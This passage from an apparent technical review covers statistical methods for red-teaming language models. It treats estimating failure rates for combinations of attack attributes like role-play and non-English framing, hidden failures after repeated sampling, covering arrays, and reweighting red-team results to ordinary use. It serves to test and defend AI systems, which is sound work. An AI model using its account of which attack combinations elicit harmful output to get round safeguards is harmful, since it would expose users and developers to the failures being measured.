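The predicted averages are almost exactly right, but between a fifth and three fifths of the questions that passed all 40 single tests had a failure that those tests missed. The averages are still accurate because the sum leaves out questions that only the combination breaks but double-counts questions that each change breaks on its own, and these errors roughly cancel.

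Failures are rare on any one combination. Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 questions correctly in the unchanged test and in all 40 tests with a single change, and only 0.5% of its answers to those questions in the combined tests were wrong. If these errors had been spread evenly and independently, 87% of the questions would have failed at least once in 400 tries. Instead, the errors were concentrated in 155 questions (29%), which averaged about seven errors each.

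Wan and Wang then asked how many of these failures a smaller set of combined tests would miss. One set used only the 25 combinations with both changes at full strength, and another used all 100 combinations in which both changes had equal strength. The table shows what share of the questions that passed each set failed on at least one other combination among the 400.

| Combined tests passed, in addition to all single tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
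|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 25.8% |
| 25 at full strength | 14.1% | 11.4% |
| 100 at equal strength | 8.1% | 7.0% |

Testing only the most extreme combinations missed about 40% of the vulnerable questions for one model and 37% for the other, partly because a stronger change doesn't include the weaker one. The typos at level 4 can fall on different words from those at level 3, so a model may handle the stronger version of a question and fail on the weaker one. Red-team attributes have the same problem, since two role-plays with the same label can differ in ways that decide whether the attack works.

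Results from other models were a better guide. Wan and Wang ranked the combinations by how often each had caused failures in the other three models, on different images. The first 25 tests in this order found about 80% of the vulnerable questions for both Qwen models. Testing the strongest changes first found 65% and 68%, and covering arrays, which include every pair of settings, found 53% and 57%. With only ten tests, the order based on other models found about 70% and the strongest-first order about 30%.

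Collecting the results needed for such a ranking from scratch would take at least 327,000 model calls, so the method makes sense mainly for teams that already have those results, such as red teams that replay stored attacks on each new model. Even then, a new safeguard may change which combinations work.

Random variation explains little of the result. When Wan and Wang reran the failures of the two Qwen models, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of comparable passes became failures. Grading errors matter somewhat more, since Wan and Wang confirmed 57 of the 71 recorded failures they reviewed by hand as valid. All four models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the exact shares may not apply to larger systems.

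In red-teaming, a joint failure probability is an average over attempts, and single-attribute results may predict it well. But that average is little help to a team that wants to know whether any combination of framing and language will get instructions for a particular crime out of the model. The team has to try many combinations on that request.

### Errors that occur together

In *M3-Test*, failures clustered in particular questions. Two other studies found similar clustering and compared it directly with what independence would predict. One covers several answers within a problem and the other covers several copies of a model answering the same question, so neither concerns red-team attributes.

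*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on logic problems in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. In some problems, the model must determine the status of several claims, and its answer counts as a complete success only if every claim is right. If a model judges each of ten claims correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it solves about 35% of the problems (0.9¹⁰). If all its errors instead fall in the same 10% of problems, it solves 90%.

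Deveci and colleagues found that observed success was higher than the independence prediction in 45 of 47 combinations of a model setting and a difficulty band. They included only combinations in which the model solved at least one problem. This may overstate the pattern somewhat, because where a model solved none, observed success would be below any positive prediction.

In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. They assigned each of four players one of two hidden conventions for what a hint means. Language models then read the opening rounds of 250 games and tried to infer each player's convention. The table shows how often three copies of the same model all misread the same player. It includes only players who had received at least one hint and so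 had given the models some evidence.

| Model | One copy wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 15.8% | 3.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 11.7% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.5% | 9.0% | 0.15% |

From the weakest model to the strongest, the error rate of a single copy falls by almost two thirds, but the chance that all three copies are wrong falls by less than half. For Opus 5.5, that chance is about 60 times what it would be if the copies' errors were independent.

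The reason is a hidden common cause, as in the example of expert and novice attackers. Some players are harder to read than others. Let p be the probability that a copy misreads a given player, and suppose that the copies' errors are independent once p is fixed. Then

P(all three wrong) = average of p³ ≥ (average of p)³

The two sides are equal only if every player is equally hard to read. If the copies always misread 10% of the players and never misread the rest, all three are wrong together 10% of the time, but the product rule gives 0.1%.

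Beaumaster and Schrater convert the joint error into a number of independent observers by dividing its logarithm by the logarithm of the single error. For Opus 5.5, ln(0.090)/ln(0.115) is 1.11, so three copies provide barely more protection than one. For GPT-5.4-mini, the result is 1.64. As a model improves, it mostly stops making the errors on which its copies disagree but keeps making the ones they share.

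Using different models slightly reduced shared errors. In teams drawn from four Claude models, all members were wrong together 7.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for three copies of Opus 5.5, even though the mixed teams' members were individually less accurate. People also make shared mistakes. In three datasets of human judgements about images, emotions and forecasts, three people were all wrong between 2.7 and 39 times as often as they would have been if their errors had been independent.

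The developer can't determine from these figures how strongly role-play and language are related among failures, or even in which direction. The closest parallel in red-teaming is sampling several responses to the same prompt. Suppose 10% of responses are harmful on average. If responses were independent and all prompts equally risky, five samples would produce at least one harmful response for 41% of prompts. If one prompt in ten always failed and the others never did, 10% of prompts would produce one, however many samples the team drew.

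### Predicting failures from inside the model

All the methods above learn from failures a team has already observed. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to predict which combinations of concepts the model will handle badly.

Their idea is that a model represents concepts as directions in the space of its activations. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. If two concepts with overlapping directions occur in the same input, they can interfere with each other, and the model may lose track of one of them. Lu and colleagues measure the overlap by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 0 at a right angle and 1 if they coincide. For a combination whose concepts involve a set S of directions a_i, the interference score is

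CI = max over i of (1/|S|) × Σ |cos(a_i, a_j)|

where the sum runs over all the other directions j in the set. Suppose three concepts have one direction each, with cosines of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 between the pairs. The direction with the most overlap has a total of 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, so the score is 0.9/3, or 0.3.

To calculate the score, a team needs inputs that contain each concept separately but not the combination. For a question about the capital of Spain asked in Spanish, Lu and colleagues take the direction for the fact from the English version of the question and the directions for Spanish from other Spanish texts. They first subtract the average activation for each type of prompt, because differences between prompt types would otherwise dominate the angles.

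They tested the score on small models trained from scratch to carry out artificial commands built from words such as "jump", "left" and "twice". The training data included between 4% and 80% of the possible commands. Accuracy was lowest on the commands with the highest scores and rose almost steadily as the team included commands with lower scores. Lu and colleagues report the same relationship in large language models, for questions that require two facts in sequence and for facts recalled in different languages.

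The score could help a red team with access to the model's activations choose which combinations to test. It ranks combinations but doesn't estimate how often they fail. The method also relies on some test results, since 10% of the data went into choosing which layer of the model to measure. Because the score adds up overlaps between pairs, it would miss a triple that fails even though its three directions are at right angles to each other.

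Failing at a task is also different from failing a safety test. Interference between Korean and a harmful request might raise the failure rate by stopping the model from recognising the request as harmful, or lower it by stopping the model from giving a useful answer. The same score could therefore mean that a combination is especially dangerous or especially harmless, and a team would have to test some of the high-scoring combinations to find out.

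## How can an estimate be checked, and which tests should come next?

Before running new attacks, a team can check a statistical model against the failures it has already found. The team can compare those failures with data simulated from the model, and test how well the model predicts failures left out of the fit. Both checks are weak for rare combinations, which usually need new tests.

### When expected counts are below one

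The textbook test of fit compares the count in each cell, O, with the count the model predicts, E. The two usual statistics are

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

G² = 2 Σ O ln(O / E)

If the model is correct and every expected count is large, both statistics roughly follow a chi-squared distribution whose mean is the number of cells, minus one, minus the number of fitted parameters. *Goodness of fit statistics for sparse contingency tables* (2010) gives the usual conditions as more than 30 observations and an expected count above 5 in every cell, although some statisticians accept a minimum of 1 or even 0.5. With 500 failures and 1,024 combinations, the average expected count is 0.49.

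Suppose a model gives all 1,024 combinations equal shares and the team has 100 failures. If the model is correct, G² averages only about 478 because most combinations have no failures, while the chi-squared distribution has a mean of 1,023. The test rejects the model if G² exceeds about 1,098. If all 100 failures fell into just 20 combinations, five in each, the model would be obviously wrong, but G² would be only 787 and the test would accept it. When expected counts are near 1, G² instead averages about 15% more than the chi-squared mean.

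X² has the right average for a fully specified model, but a few cells can dominate it. One failure in a cell with an expected count of 0.01 adds 98 to the total.

A parametric bootstrap replaces the chi-squared distribution with simulations:

1. Fit the model and calculate the statistic.
2. Simulate a data set of the same size from the fitted model.
3. Refit the model to the simulated data and calculate the statistic again.
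4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the proportion of simulated statistics at least as large as the real one.

*Sequential Implementation of Monte Carlo Tests with Uniformly Bounded Resampling Risk* tests for independence in a table with 39 observations and 35 cells. The chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.031, and the bootstrap gives 0.041 after 1,000 simulations and 0.040 after 8,574. With 1,000 simulations, the standard error of the bootstrap p-value is about 0.006, so another run could give a value above 0.05 by chance.

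The bootstrap also has problems in sparse tables, and *A generalized ordinal quasi-symmetry model and its separability for analyzing multi-way tables* (2024) warns against relying fully on either method. One problem is that the bootstrap simulates data from the fitted model. If two linked attributes never appeared together in the original data, an unsmoothed tree gives that pair a share of zero, and no simulated data set will contain it.

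A posterior predictive check is the Bayesian version. It draws new parameters from the posterior before each simulation, so it allows for uncertainty about their values. It tends to be lenient because it tests the model on the same failures used to fit it.

With either method, the team can choose a statistic that matches its concern. In the example of expert and novice attackers, a tree exactly reproduces the table for each pair of techniques it links, so a check on those pairs would find nothing wrong. But the tree predicts that 8.4% of failures have all ten techniques, while the true share is 17.4%. If 17 of 100 failures have all ten, the tree would produce a count at least that high only 0.4% of the time, treating its parameters as known.

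### Scoring failures that the model has not seen

A team can compare models by fitting them to some of the failures and scoring them on the rest. The held-out log score is the average logarithm of the share a model predicted for each held-out failure's combination of attributes. A score closer to zero is better.

Suppose the developer from the running example holds out four failures. Two have none of the three attributes, one has only role-play and multi-turn, and one has all three.

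| Held-out failure | Tree's share | Logarithm | Independence share | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 45% | −0.80 | 33.6% | −1.09 |
| None of the three | 45% | −0.80 | 33.6% | −1.09 |
| Role-play and multi-turn only | 13% | −2.04 | 9.6% | −2.34 |
| All three | 7% | −2.66 | 2.4% | −3.73 |
| Average | | −1.57 | | −2.06 |

The tree scores better by 0.49 nats, but four failures are too few to show that it is the better model. If the tree were exactly right, its long-run average advantage per failure would be the 0.110 nats of mutual information in its links. With 100 held-out failures, the standard error of the average difference would be about 0.046, small enough to make that advantage fairly clear.

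A good average score can hide a large error in a rare combination. Suppose a severe combination makes up 0.5% of failures, and one model estimates it at 0.05% but has everything else in the right proportions. This error lowers the model's average log score by only 0.007 nats. A second model estimates the most common combination at 52% when its true share is 45%, but splits the remaining failures correctly among the other combinations, including the severe one. Its score falls by 0.010 nats, so the first model ranks higher. There is also a 37% chance that a held-out set of 200 failures contains no examples of the severe combination.

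The team should also score severe combinations separately. If each one is too rare to check alone, the team can add up their predicted counts and compare the total with the number observed. A model that predicts one severe failure in the held-out data when there are six is probably unsafe to use for those combinations, even if its average score is good.

### Estimating the error of a smoothed failure rate

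The log score compares models of shares among failures. For failure rates, a team may need to choose between a direct estimate and several ways of shrinking it. Ideally, it would compare the estimators' mean squared errors, but computing those exactly requires the true rates.

*Design-Based Cross-Validation for Comparing Small Area Estimators* (Dong and Li, 2026) develops a method for household surveys, which Kawano and colleagues refined for AI evaluation. The method randomly splits the labelled attempts for each combination into, say, five parts, or folds. It fits an estimator without one fold, compares the result with the direct estimate from that fold, and repeats this for each fold. The average squared difference, called the naive score, is too high because the held-out direct estimates are themselves noisy.

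For example, if a combination has a true failure rate of 20% and 100 labelled attempts, the direct estimate from all of them has a variance, d, of 0.2 × 0.8/100 = 0.0016. Each fold has only 20 attempts, so its direct estimate has a variance of 0.008. This noise adds to the score of every estimator, however accurate it is.

The first correction, from Dong and Li, subtracts the variance between the folds' direct estimates and adds twice the covariance between those estimates and the fits made without each fold. This removes the error from splitting the sample, but not the sampling error in the sample as a whole. If the 100 attempts happen to include too many failures, every fold tends to have too many, so estimators that follow the sample closely get better scores.

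Dong and Li could only put a bound on this second error. Kawano and colleagues estimate it, assuming that leaving out one fold changes the fit only slightly on average. Their corrected score is

naive score − v + 2c − d + 2 × Cov(direct estimate, candidate)

where v and c are the variance and covariance from the first correction. The last covariance equals d if the candidate is the direct estimate itself, and zero if it is a fixed prediction that uses no labels. For a Fay–Herriot estimate, it is approximately the posterior variance.

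The table uses these formulas to compare the example's direct estimate with a fixed prediction that is 4 percentage points too high. It shows the square root of each expected score, in percentage points.

| Score | Direct estimate | Fixed prediction |
|---|---|---|
| True error when fitted to 80 attempts | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Naive score | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| After the first correction | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| After both corrections | 4.5 | 4.0 |

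Applying only the first correction would lead to choosing the wrong estimator. The naive score ranks the two estimators correctly because the noise adds the same amount to both scores, but it makes the error look more than twice as large as it is.

Kawano and colleagues found much the same with real data. They drew 100 samples, each containing 10% of the user ratings described earlier, and used four procedures to choose among seven estimators. Two were cross-validation with and without the corrections, and the other two split the labels into separate samples for fitting and checking.

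| Procedure | True error of the chosen estimator | Rank correlation with the true order | Reported error divided by true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected cross-validation | 1.54 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Naive cross-validation | 1.53 | 0.88 | 4.00 |
| Two samples, split 50/50 | 1.56 | 0.78 | 2.59 |
| Two samples, split 80/20 | 1.68 | 0.62 | 3.54 |

The corrections didn't improve the choice of estimator, but they made the reported error credible, so a team could use that error to decide whether it has enough labels. In these data, Dong and Li's bound was too wide to choose between any two estimators.

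This method requires a random sample with several attempts per combination, so it can validate estimates for pairs or broad groups but not for cells with two or three attempts. To check estimates for combinations that nobody has tried, a team can leave out all the data on one tested combination and predict its result from the others. Dong and Li criticise using this approach to compare smoothed estimates, because it measures extrapolation and can reverse the correct ranking. However, a team estimating an untested combination does need to measure extrapolation.

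### Covering every pair

If the checks leave too much doubt, the team needs new tests. A covering array is a set of tests in which every combination of values for any t attributes appears at least once. The number t is the array's strength, so a two-way array covers every pair of values for any two attributes.

Two-way arrays can be very small. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, show that six tests cover every pair of values for ten yes/no attributes, out of 1,024 possible tests. For yes/no attributes, the minimum is the smallest N for which the number of attributes is at most

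C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉)

This is the number of ways to choose ⌈N/2⌉ items from N − 1. For N = 6, it is C(5, 3) = 10. Finding the smallest array becomes NP-hard when some pairs of values are impossible.

For the developer's three attributes, four tests are enough:

| Test | Role-play | Multi-turn | Non-English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

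Any two columns of the array contain all four combinations of yes and no, but no test has all three attributes. The system described earlier, which fails only when exactly one or all three attributes are present, would pass all four tests and fail on all four combinations that the array leaves out.

With ten attributes, six tests can include at most six of the eight possible settings of any three, so they miss at least a quarter of all three-way settings. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, cite studies of conventional software in which two-way testing could detect over 70% of faults and three-way testing about 90%. Those percentages may not apply to language models, whose responses vary. If a pair of attributes causes failure in 10% of attempts, one test will usually miss it, and the team would have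 to run the whole six-test array 29 times (174 tests) for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure.

The guarantee also depends on how the team defines its attributes. Each test in Wan and Wang's library combines one of 20 image changes with one of 20 question changes. If each change counts as a single value, covering every pair takes all 400 tests. If the type and strength of each change are separate attributes, 25 tests are enough to cover every pair of values, but not every pairing of an image change with a question change.

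On average, these smaller arrays found more of the two Qwen models' vulnerable questions than random tests, which found about 43% and 44%. But even the best of the 64 arrays that Wan and Wang built found fewer than trying the strongest changes first did. A covering array is a reasonable way to start when a team knows little about where failures occur, but it is less useful once the team has results to learn from.

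### Testing where plausible models disagree

A team with several plausible models can choose the tests on which the models' predictions differ most, relative to sampling noise. If all the models predict the same result for a test, running it cannot show which model is right, even if that result is a high failure rate.

For the developer, independence predicts that 2.4% of failures have all three attributes, and the tree predicts 7%. To tell these apart, someone has to code failures on all three attributes. If p₀ is 2.4% and p₁ is 7%, the number needed is

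n = [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

A one-sided test at the 5% level has z₁ = 1.645, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of rejecting 2.4% if the true share is 7%, has z₂ = 0.842. This gives

n = (1.645 × 0.153 + 0.842 × 0.255)² / 0.046² ≈ 103

The formula's normal approximation is slightly optimistic here. With 103 failures, an exact test rejects a share of 2.4% if at least six have all three attributes, which happens about 74% of the time when the true share is 7%. The developer may not need new attacks, because coders can often recover the missing attributes from old transcripts. They should code a random sample of the failures in the pool.

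Smaller differences cost far more. Telling 7% from 5%, which also fits all three pair tables, takes about 820 failures.

The number of failures needed to tell two models apart depends on which combination is checked. In the expert and novice example, the tree and the latent-class model give similar shares for three techniques that the tree links in a row, 33.6% and 36.5%, so telling the models apart takes about 1,700 failures. Their shares for all ten techniques are 8.4% and 17.4%, so about 75 failures are enough.

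The same approach works for failure rates. The simplest regression predicts that 8% of attempts at the developer's triple fail, and a regression with an interaction between role-play and language predicts 14.8%. About 120 attempts at the triple would distinguish the two predictions. Only 1% of attempts in the developer's campaign had all three attributes, so collecting 120 with the same mix would take about 12,000 attempts.

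This strategy only distinguishes between the models on the list. If all of them leave out the same interaction, their estimates for some combination may be similar but wrong. To catch such errors, a team can keep part of its budget for combinations picked at random.

### Looking again at prompts that passed

A model can also help decide which apparently safe prompts to test further. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested two small models on 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark. They first sampled five responses to each prompt, then sampled 150 in a separate run to find failures that the first run had missed.

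| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, five per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with no failure in five | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts that failed in the deeper run | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |
| Failure share in the highest-ranked tenth | 40.8% | 7.1% |

Five responses per prompt were enough to estimate the overall failure rate, but they missed about half of the prompts that could produce a failure in Qwen and most of those in Gemma.

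To find the missed prompts, Broadwater and Broadwater trained boosted decision trees on the five-response results. The inputs were text features, such as length and vocabulary, and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The trees scored each prompt without using its own results or those of other prompts with the same intent. Among prompts with no failures in the first run, the highest-ranked tenth contained 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

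Testing only that tenth of the Qwen prompts would take about 74,000 responses instead of 738,000. Ranking prompts by their similarity to prompts that had already failed is simpler and did almost as well. But roughly three quarters or more of the hidden failures were outside the top tenth, so a low score doesn't show that a prompt is safe.

Some of the hidden failures may also be grading errors. The automated judge agreed with a human on 80% of 200 responses. If a judge independently misgraded one in 1,000 safe responses, 14% of prompts that never produce unsafe responses would still appear to fail at least once in 150 tries. People should therefore review failures that appear only once or twice in a deep run.

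The study ranked prompts, not combinations of attributes, and did not test whether the ranking transfers to new domains. A red team could still apply the same procedure to combinations that have a few clean attempts each, and use the regression's predictions to decide which to test further.

### Correcting for how the team chose its tests

As a team gets better at choosing tests that fail, its raw failure rate becomes less representative of the whole system. Weighting each result by the inverse of the probability that the team would select that test corrects for this.

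Suppose a team has 1,000 possible tests. It runs all 100 that a model ranks as most dangerous and a random 90 of the other 900. Forty of the first group fail, and nine of the second. The raw failure rate is 49/190, or 26%. Each test in the second group had a 10% chance of selection, so it represents ten tests. The weighted estimate is

(40 × 1 + 9 × 10) / 1,000 = 13%

The team has to record the selection probabilities when it chooses the tests, especially if those probabilities change after each round. Weighting can't correct for tests that had no chance of selection. If the team had run only the top 100, the results would give no direct information about the other 900.

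Collecting more data doesn't fix the problem either. Kawano and colleagues simulated a biased sample of user ratings in which rejected responses were about twice as likely as others to be labelled. The error in the average persisted as the sample grew. The intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have, and correcting the estimates with an AI judge's scores didn't solve this.

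The alternative to weighting is to model the choice of tests. If the team chose tests only by their recorded attributes, it can estimate a failure rate for each combination and average the rates using the mix of attempts it cares about:

P(F) = Σ P(F | a) × P(a)

Testing one combination more often then makes its rate more precise without giving it too much influence on the total. But if red-teamers also chose attempts by something they didn't record, such as a hint of weakness in the previous reply, the rates may be wrong. Kawano and colleagues point out that the labelled data can't be used to check assumptions about how attempts were chosen.

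Stopping rules can cause a similar error. Suppose attempts fail independently 10% of the time and each red-teamer stops after the first failure. Averaging the red-teamers' individual failure rates gives about 26%, because some find a failure on their first or second try and so have rates of 100% or 50%. Dividing all failures by all attempts gives about 10% when there are many red-teamers.

### What to report for each combination

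For each combination, a report should give the combination's own count, the model's estimate, an interval, the range across plausible models, and whether anyone has tested the combination, because a single smoothed percentage doesn't show how much of it comes from data.

The table does this for the developer's triple and for a second combination that has the same predicted failure rate but no attempts.

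| Quantity | Own count | Estimate | 95% interval | Range across models | Ever tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple's share among failures | 0 of 20 failures | 4.4% | 2.1% to 7.7% | 2.4% to 7% | Yes |
| Triple's failure rate | 2 of 10 attempts | 11.1% | 3% to 23% | 4.3% to 14.8% | Yes |
| Second combination's failure rate | 0 of 0 attempts | 8% | 1% to 20% | 4.3% to 14.8% | No |

The first estimate uses a uniform prior for the share between 2% and 8%, the limits set by the pair tables. The failure-rate estimates use the beta prior with a mean of 8% and a weight of about 28 attempts. The ranges come from the models' predictions made without the combination's own count. An interval reflects uncertainty under one model and prior, so it can be narrow even when another reasonable model gives a very different answer.

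Filling in the last column can require inference, because an archive of failures doesn't normally show which combinations the team tried without success. None of the 20 coded failures has all three attributes, but the pair tables imply that at least 2% of failures in the pool do, so someone must have tried all three together. No such evidence exists for the second combination, and the report should state that its 8% is entirely a prediction.

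## Do estimates from red-team data hold for ordinary use?

Every estimate so far describes the attempts a red team made and the failures it recorded. Someone deciding whether to release a system usually wants to know how often it will fail for its users. That rate can be very different, because red-teamers make different requests than users do, often record only some attempts, write many variants of the same attack, and rely on judges who make mistakes. Each problem has a remedy, but the remedies require data that many teams don't collect.

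### Users make different requests

Suppose Korean role-play fails in 10% of attempts and plain English requests fail in 1%. A red team that divides its attempts evenly between the two measures a failure rate of 5.5%. If Korean role-play makes up 2% of actual use and plain English requests the other 98%, the rate in use is

0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.2%

To estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, we can take the weighted average of failure rates from the previous section and replace the red team's mix of attempts, P_test(a), with the mix in ordinary use, P_use(a). Statisticians call this reweighting.

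The shares among failures change even more. Korean role-play accounts for 91% of failures in the red-team data but only 17% of failures in ordinary use. A team that archived only failures can reweight these shares if it also knows how often it attempted each combination. It multiplies each share by P_use(a)/P_test(a) and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

The reweighted estimate can be imprecise. With 500 attempts at each combination, its standard error is 0.44 percentage points. Nearly all of that error comes from the plain English requests, where the team expects only five failures. If the team instead uses 900 of its 1,000 attempts on Korean role-play, the standard error rises to 0.98 points, almost as large as the estimate. A red team should concentrate on weak spots, but it then learns little about the overall failure rate in ordinary use.

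The mix of prompts in ordinary use also changes. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) examined 192 shifts in real prompts over time, between user groups and between regions. Even moderate shifts coincided with large drops in performance, 73% on average. The study measured how well models followed instructions, not how safely they behaved, but its results are a reason to distrust weights taken from last year's logs.

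A more serious problem is that reweighting assumes a combination fails equally often for red-teamers and users. Red-teamers may use Korean role-play to get instructions for a crime, while most users want a story. If both combinations fail a tenth as often for users, the true rate is 0.12% and the reweighted estimate is ten times too high.

Small differences in wording can greatly change how often a model gives harmful responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used 25 rewrites of harmful queries in its experiments and found that rewriting a query could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

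*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) concludes that a harm estimate for a single query does not indicate how the model will behave in general.

Kaur compared two public benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. On two measures of text similarity, prompts within the benchmarks scored 0.18 and 0.19 against each other, while benchmark prompts scored 0.057 and 0.055 against user queries. These scores don't show that the benchmarks are far from real attacks, and Kaur doesn't claim they do. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question.

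A team can make the prompts within each combination more alike by recording more attributes, such as the purpose of the request, but this leaves even more combinations with no data.

A developer with access to real conversations can start from those instead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes a uniform sample of past traffic and has the new model respond to it. For six of nine categories of disallowed content, this predicted the rate in use better than a set of "Challenging Prompts" did. Those prompts also came from real traffic but had been selected for being adversarial, and that selection alone was enough to distort the rates.

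The simulation can be wrong because users bring different requests to the new model, or because the simulated environment differs from the real one, for example in how tools behave. Developers can measure the second error by running the current model through the simulation and comparing the simulated failure rate with the actual one. The two errors can partly cancel, so an accurate prediction doesn't prove that either is small. A uniform sample also contains few rare failures. If one response in 100,000 is harmful, a team needs about 300,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

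### Missing attempts can link unrelated attributes

Many archives hold only failures, or only the failures that testers chose to report. Both kinds of selection can make attributes correlated in the archive even when they are unrelated among all attempts.

Suppose a team makes 4,000 attempts, split equally among the four combinations of role-play and language. The failure rate is 2% with neither attribute, and each attribute adds 8 percentage points. Testers report every failure with both attributes, because those look most impressive, and one in ten of the other failures.

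| Attributes present | All attempts | Failures | Reported failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 | 20 | 2 |
| Role-play only | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Non-English only | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Both | 1,000 | 180 | 180 |
| Odds ratio | 1 | 0.36 | 3.6 |

An odds ratio of 1 means that the attributes are unrelated. Among failures, they are negatively related, since 83% of failures without role-play are non-English, compared with 64% of those with role-play. Their mutual information is 0.019 nats. With 400 failures, the mutual information between two unrelated attributes would exceed 0.005 nats in only 5% of samples, so a team would reasonably take the 0.019 as evidence of a real link. Among reported failures, the relationship is positive.

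The link among failures follows from Bayes' rule. If attributes a and b are independent among attempts, then

P(a, b | F) = P(a) × P(b) × P(F | a, b) / P(F)

Attributes a and b stay independent among failures only if the failure rate is a product of one factor for a and one for b. Here their effects add, so the attributes are linked among failures. A tree fitted to all 400 failures would still estimate the shares among failures correctly, but the link doesn't show that testers avoided combining the attributes or that one attribute weakens the other. A tree fitted to the reports would get even those shares wrong.

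A team that knows the reporting probabilities can correct for the selection by counting each report from the first three rows ten times. Testers rarely know these probabilities and can't estimate them from the reports alone.

Even mild selection can cause errors that more data won't remove, as the biased sample of PRISM ratings in the previous section showed. Kawano and colleagues sampled the responses that users had chosen over an alternative at 0.54 times the rate of the other responses. Users rated chosen responses about 28 points higher on average, and the sampling formula implies that they had chosen roughly two in five. From these figures, we estimate that the biased samples would put average satisfaction about 3.7 points too low, whatever their size. In random samples, the typical error for a domain was 2.5 points with 10% of the ratings and 1.7 with 20%. With a bias of 3.7 points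 added to errors of that size, a 95% interval would contain the true value only roughly 70% of the time with 10% of the ratings, and 40% with 20%. Coverage falls because more data narrows the interval without removing the bias, which the statistician Xiao-Li Meng called the Big Data Paradox.

Meng's formula for this bias, in standard deviations of the outcome, is

ρ × √((1 − f) / f)

where f is the fraction sampled and ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and the outcome. In a 5% sample, Kawano and colleagues put ρ at only 0.029, which gives a bias of 0.126 standard deviations. A random sample of 63 ratings has a standard error of the same size, so about 3,400 biased ratings are worth no more than 63 random ones for estimating the overall average.

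The AI judge's scores couldn't fix this bias because they differed by only about 5 points between the responses chosen for labeling and the others. Prediction-powered estimators, which use such scores to correct the sample, would remove less than a fifth of the bias. Kawano and colleagues recommend choosing responses to label at random, with known probabilities, rather than relying on complaints, automatic flags or what reviewers happen to notice.

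### Skilled attackers choose different attacks

Even with a complete record, a team can mistake the effect of an attacker's skill for the effect of an attribute. Suppose experts succeed in 20% of attempts and novices in 2%, whether or not they use role-play. Experts use role-play in 80% of their attempts and novices in 20%. If each group makes half the attempts, 16.4% of attempts with role-play succeed, compared with 5.6% of attempts without it, even though role-play has no effect.

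Comparing attempts within each skill level removes the false effect, but only if the team has recorded skill. Random assignment removes it even without that record. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) used random assignment in a public game in which players try to make a model reveal a password. For each of more than 15,000 players, they randomly drew the model, the type of application and the order of three defences, so differences in success between the defences can't come from better players having picked the easier ones.

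But players reached the three defences only after beating an easier level. In the general chatbot version, 38% of sessions at that level failed against GPT-4o-mini and 20% against GPT-4, so the players who continued against GPT-4o-mini were probably more skilled on average. Pfister and colleagues therefore compare models only by how much security each defence adds to the easier level. Players also chose their own attack techniques, so the random assignment can't show whether role-play works better than, say, asking for the password in code. To find out, a red team would have to assign techniques to testers at random.

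### Ten variants of one attack

Red-teamers often find a promising attack and try many versions of it. If versions of the same attack tend to succeed or fail together, they provide less information than separate attacks would. With m variants in each group and a correlation of ρ between outcomes in the same group, n attempts are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The denominator is the factor by which the correlation increases the variance of the average. For 500 attempts in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5, it is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the effective sample is about 91.

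If 5% of the attempts fail, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points instead of 1.0. Writing more variants barely helps, because as m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of groups divided by ρ. These 50 groups can therefore never give more information than 100 independent attempts. If the team instead wrote two variants each of 250 attacks, its 500 attempts would give as much information as about 333 independent ones.

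The effect on links between attributes can be worse, because variants usually share their language and framing exactly. A pair table built from 50 failed attacks with ten variants each has 500 entries but only 50 independent observations. The upward bias in the mutual information of two unrelated yes/no attributes is 0.010 nats, ten times the bias the team would calculate from 500 entries.

The usual remedy is to treat each group of related attempts as one unit. The team resamples whole groups in a bootstrap, and when it tests a model on held-out data, it keeps all variants of an attack in either the training data or the held-out data. This requires a record of which attempts are related. Testers copy from each other and from the internet, so attempts by different testers may belong to the same group.

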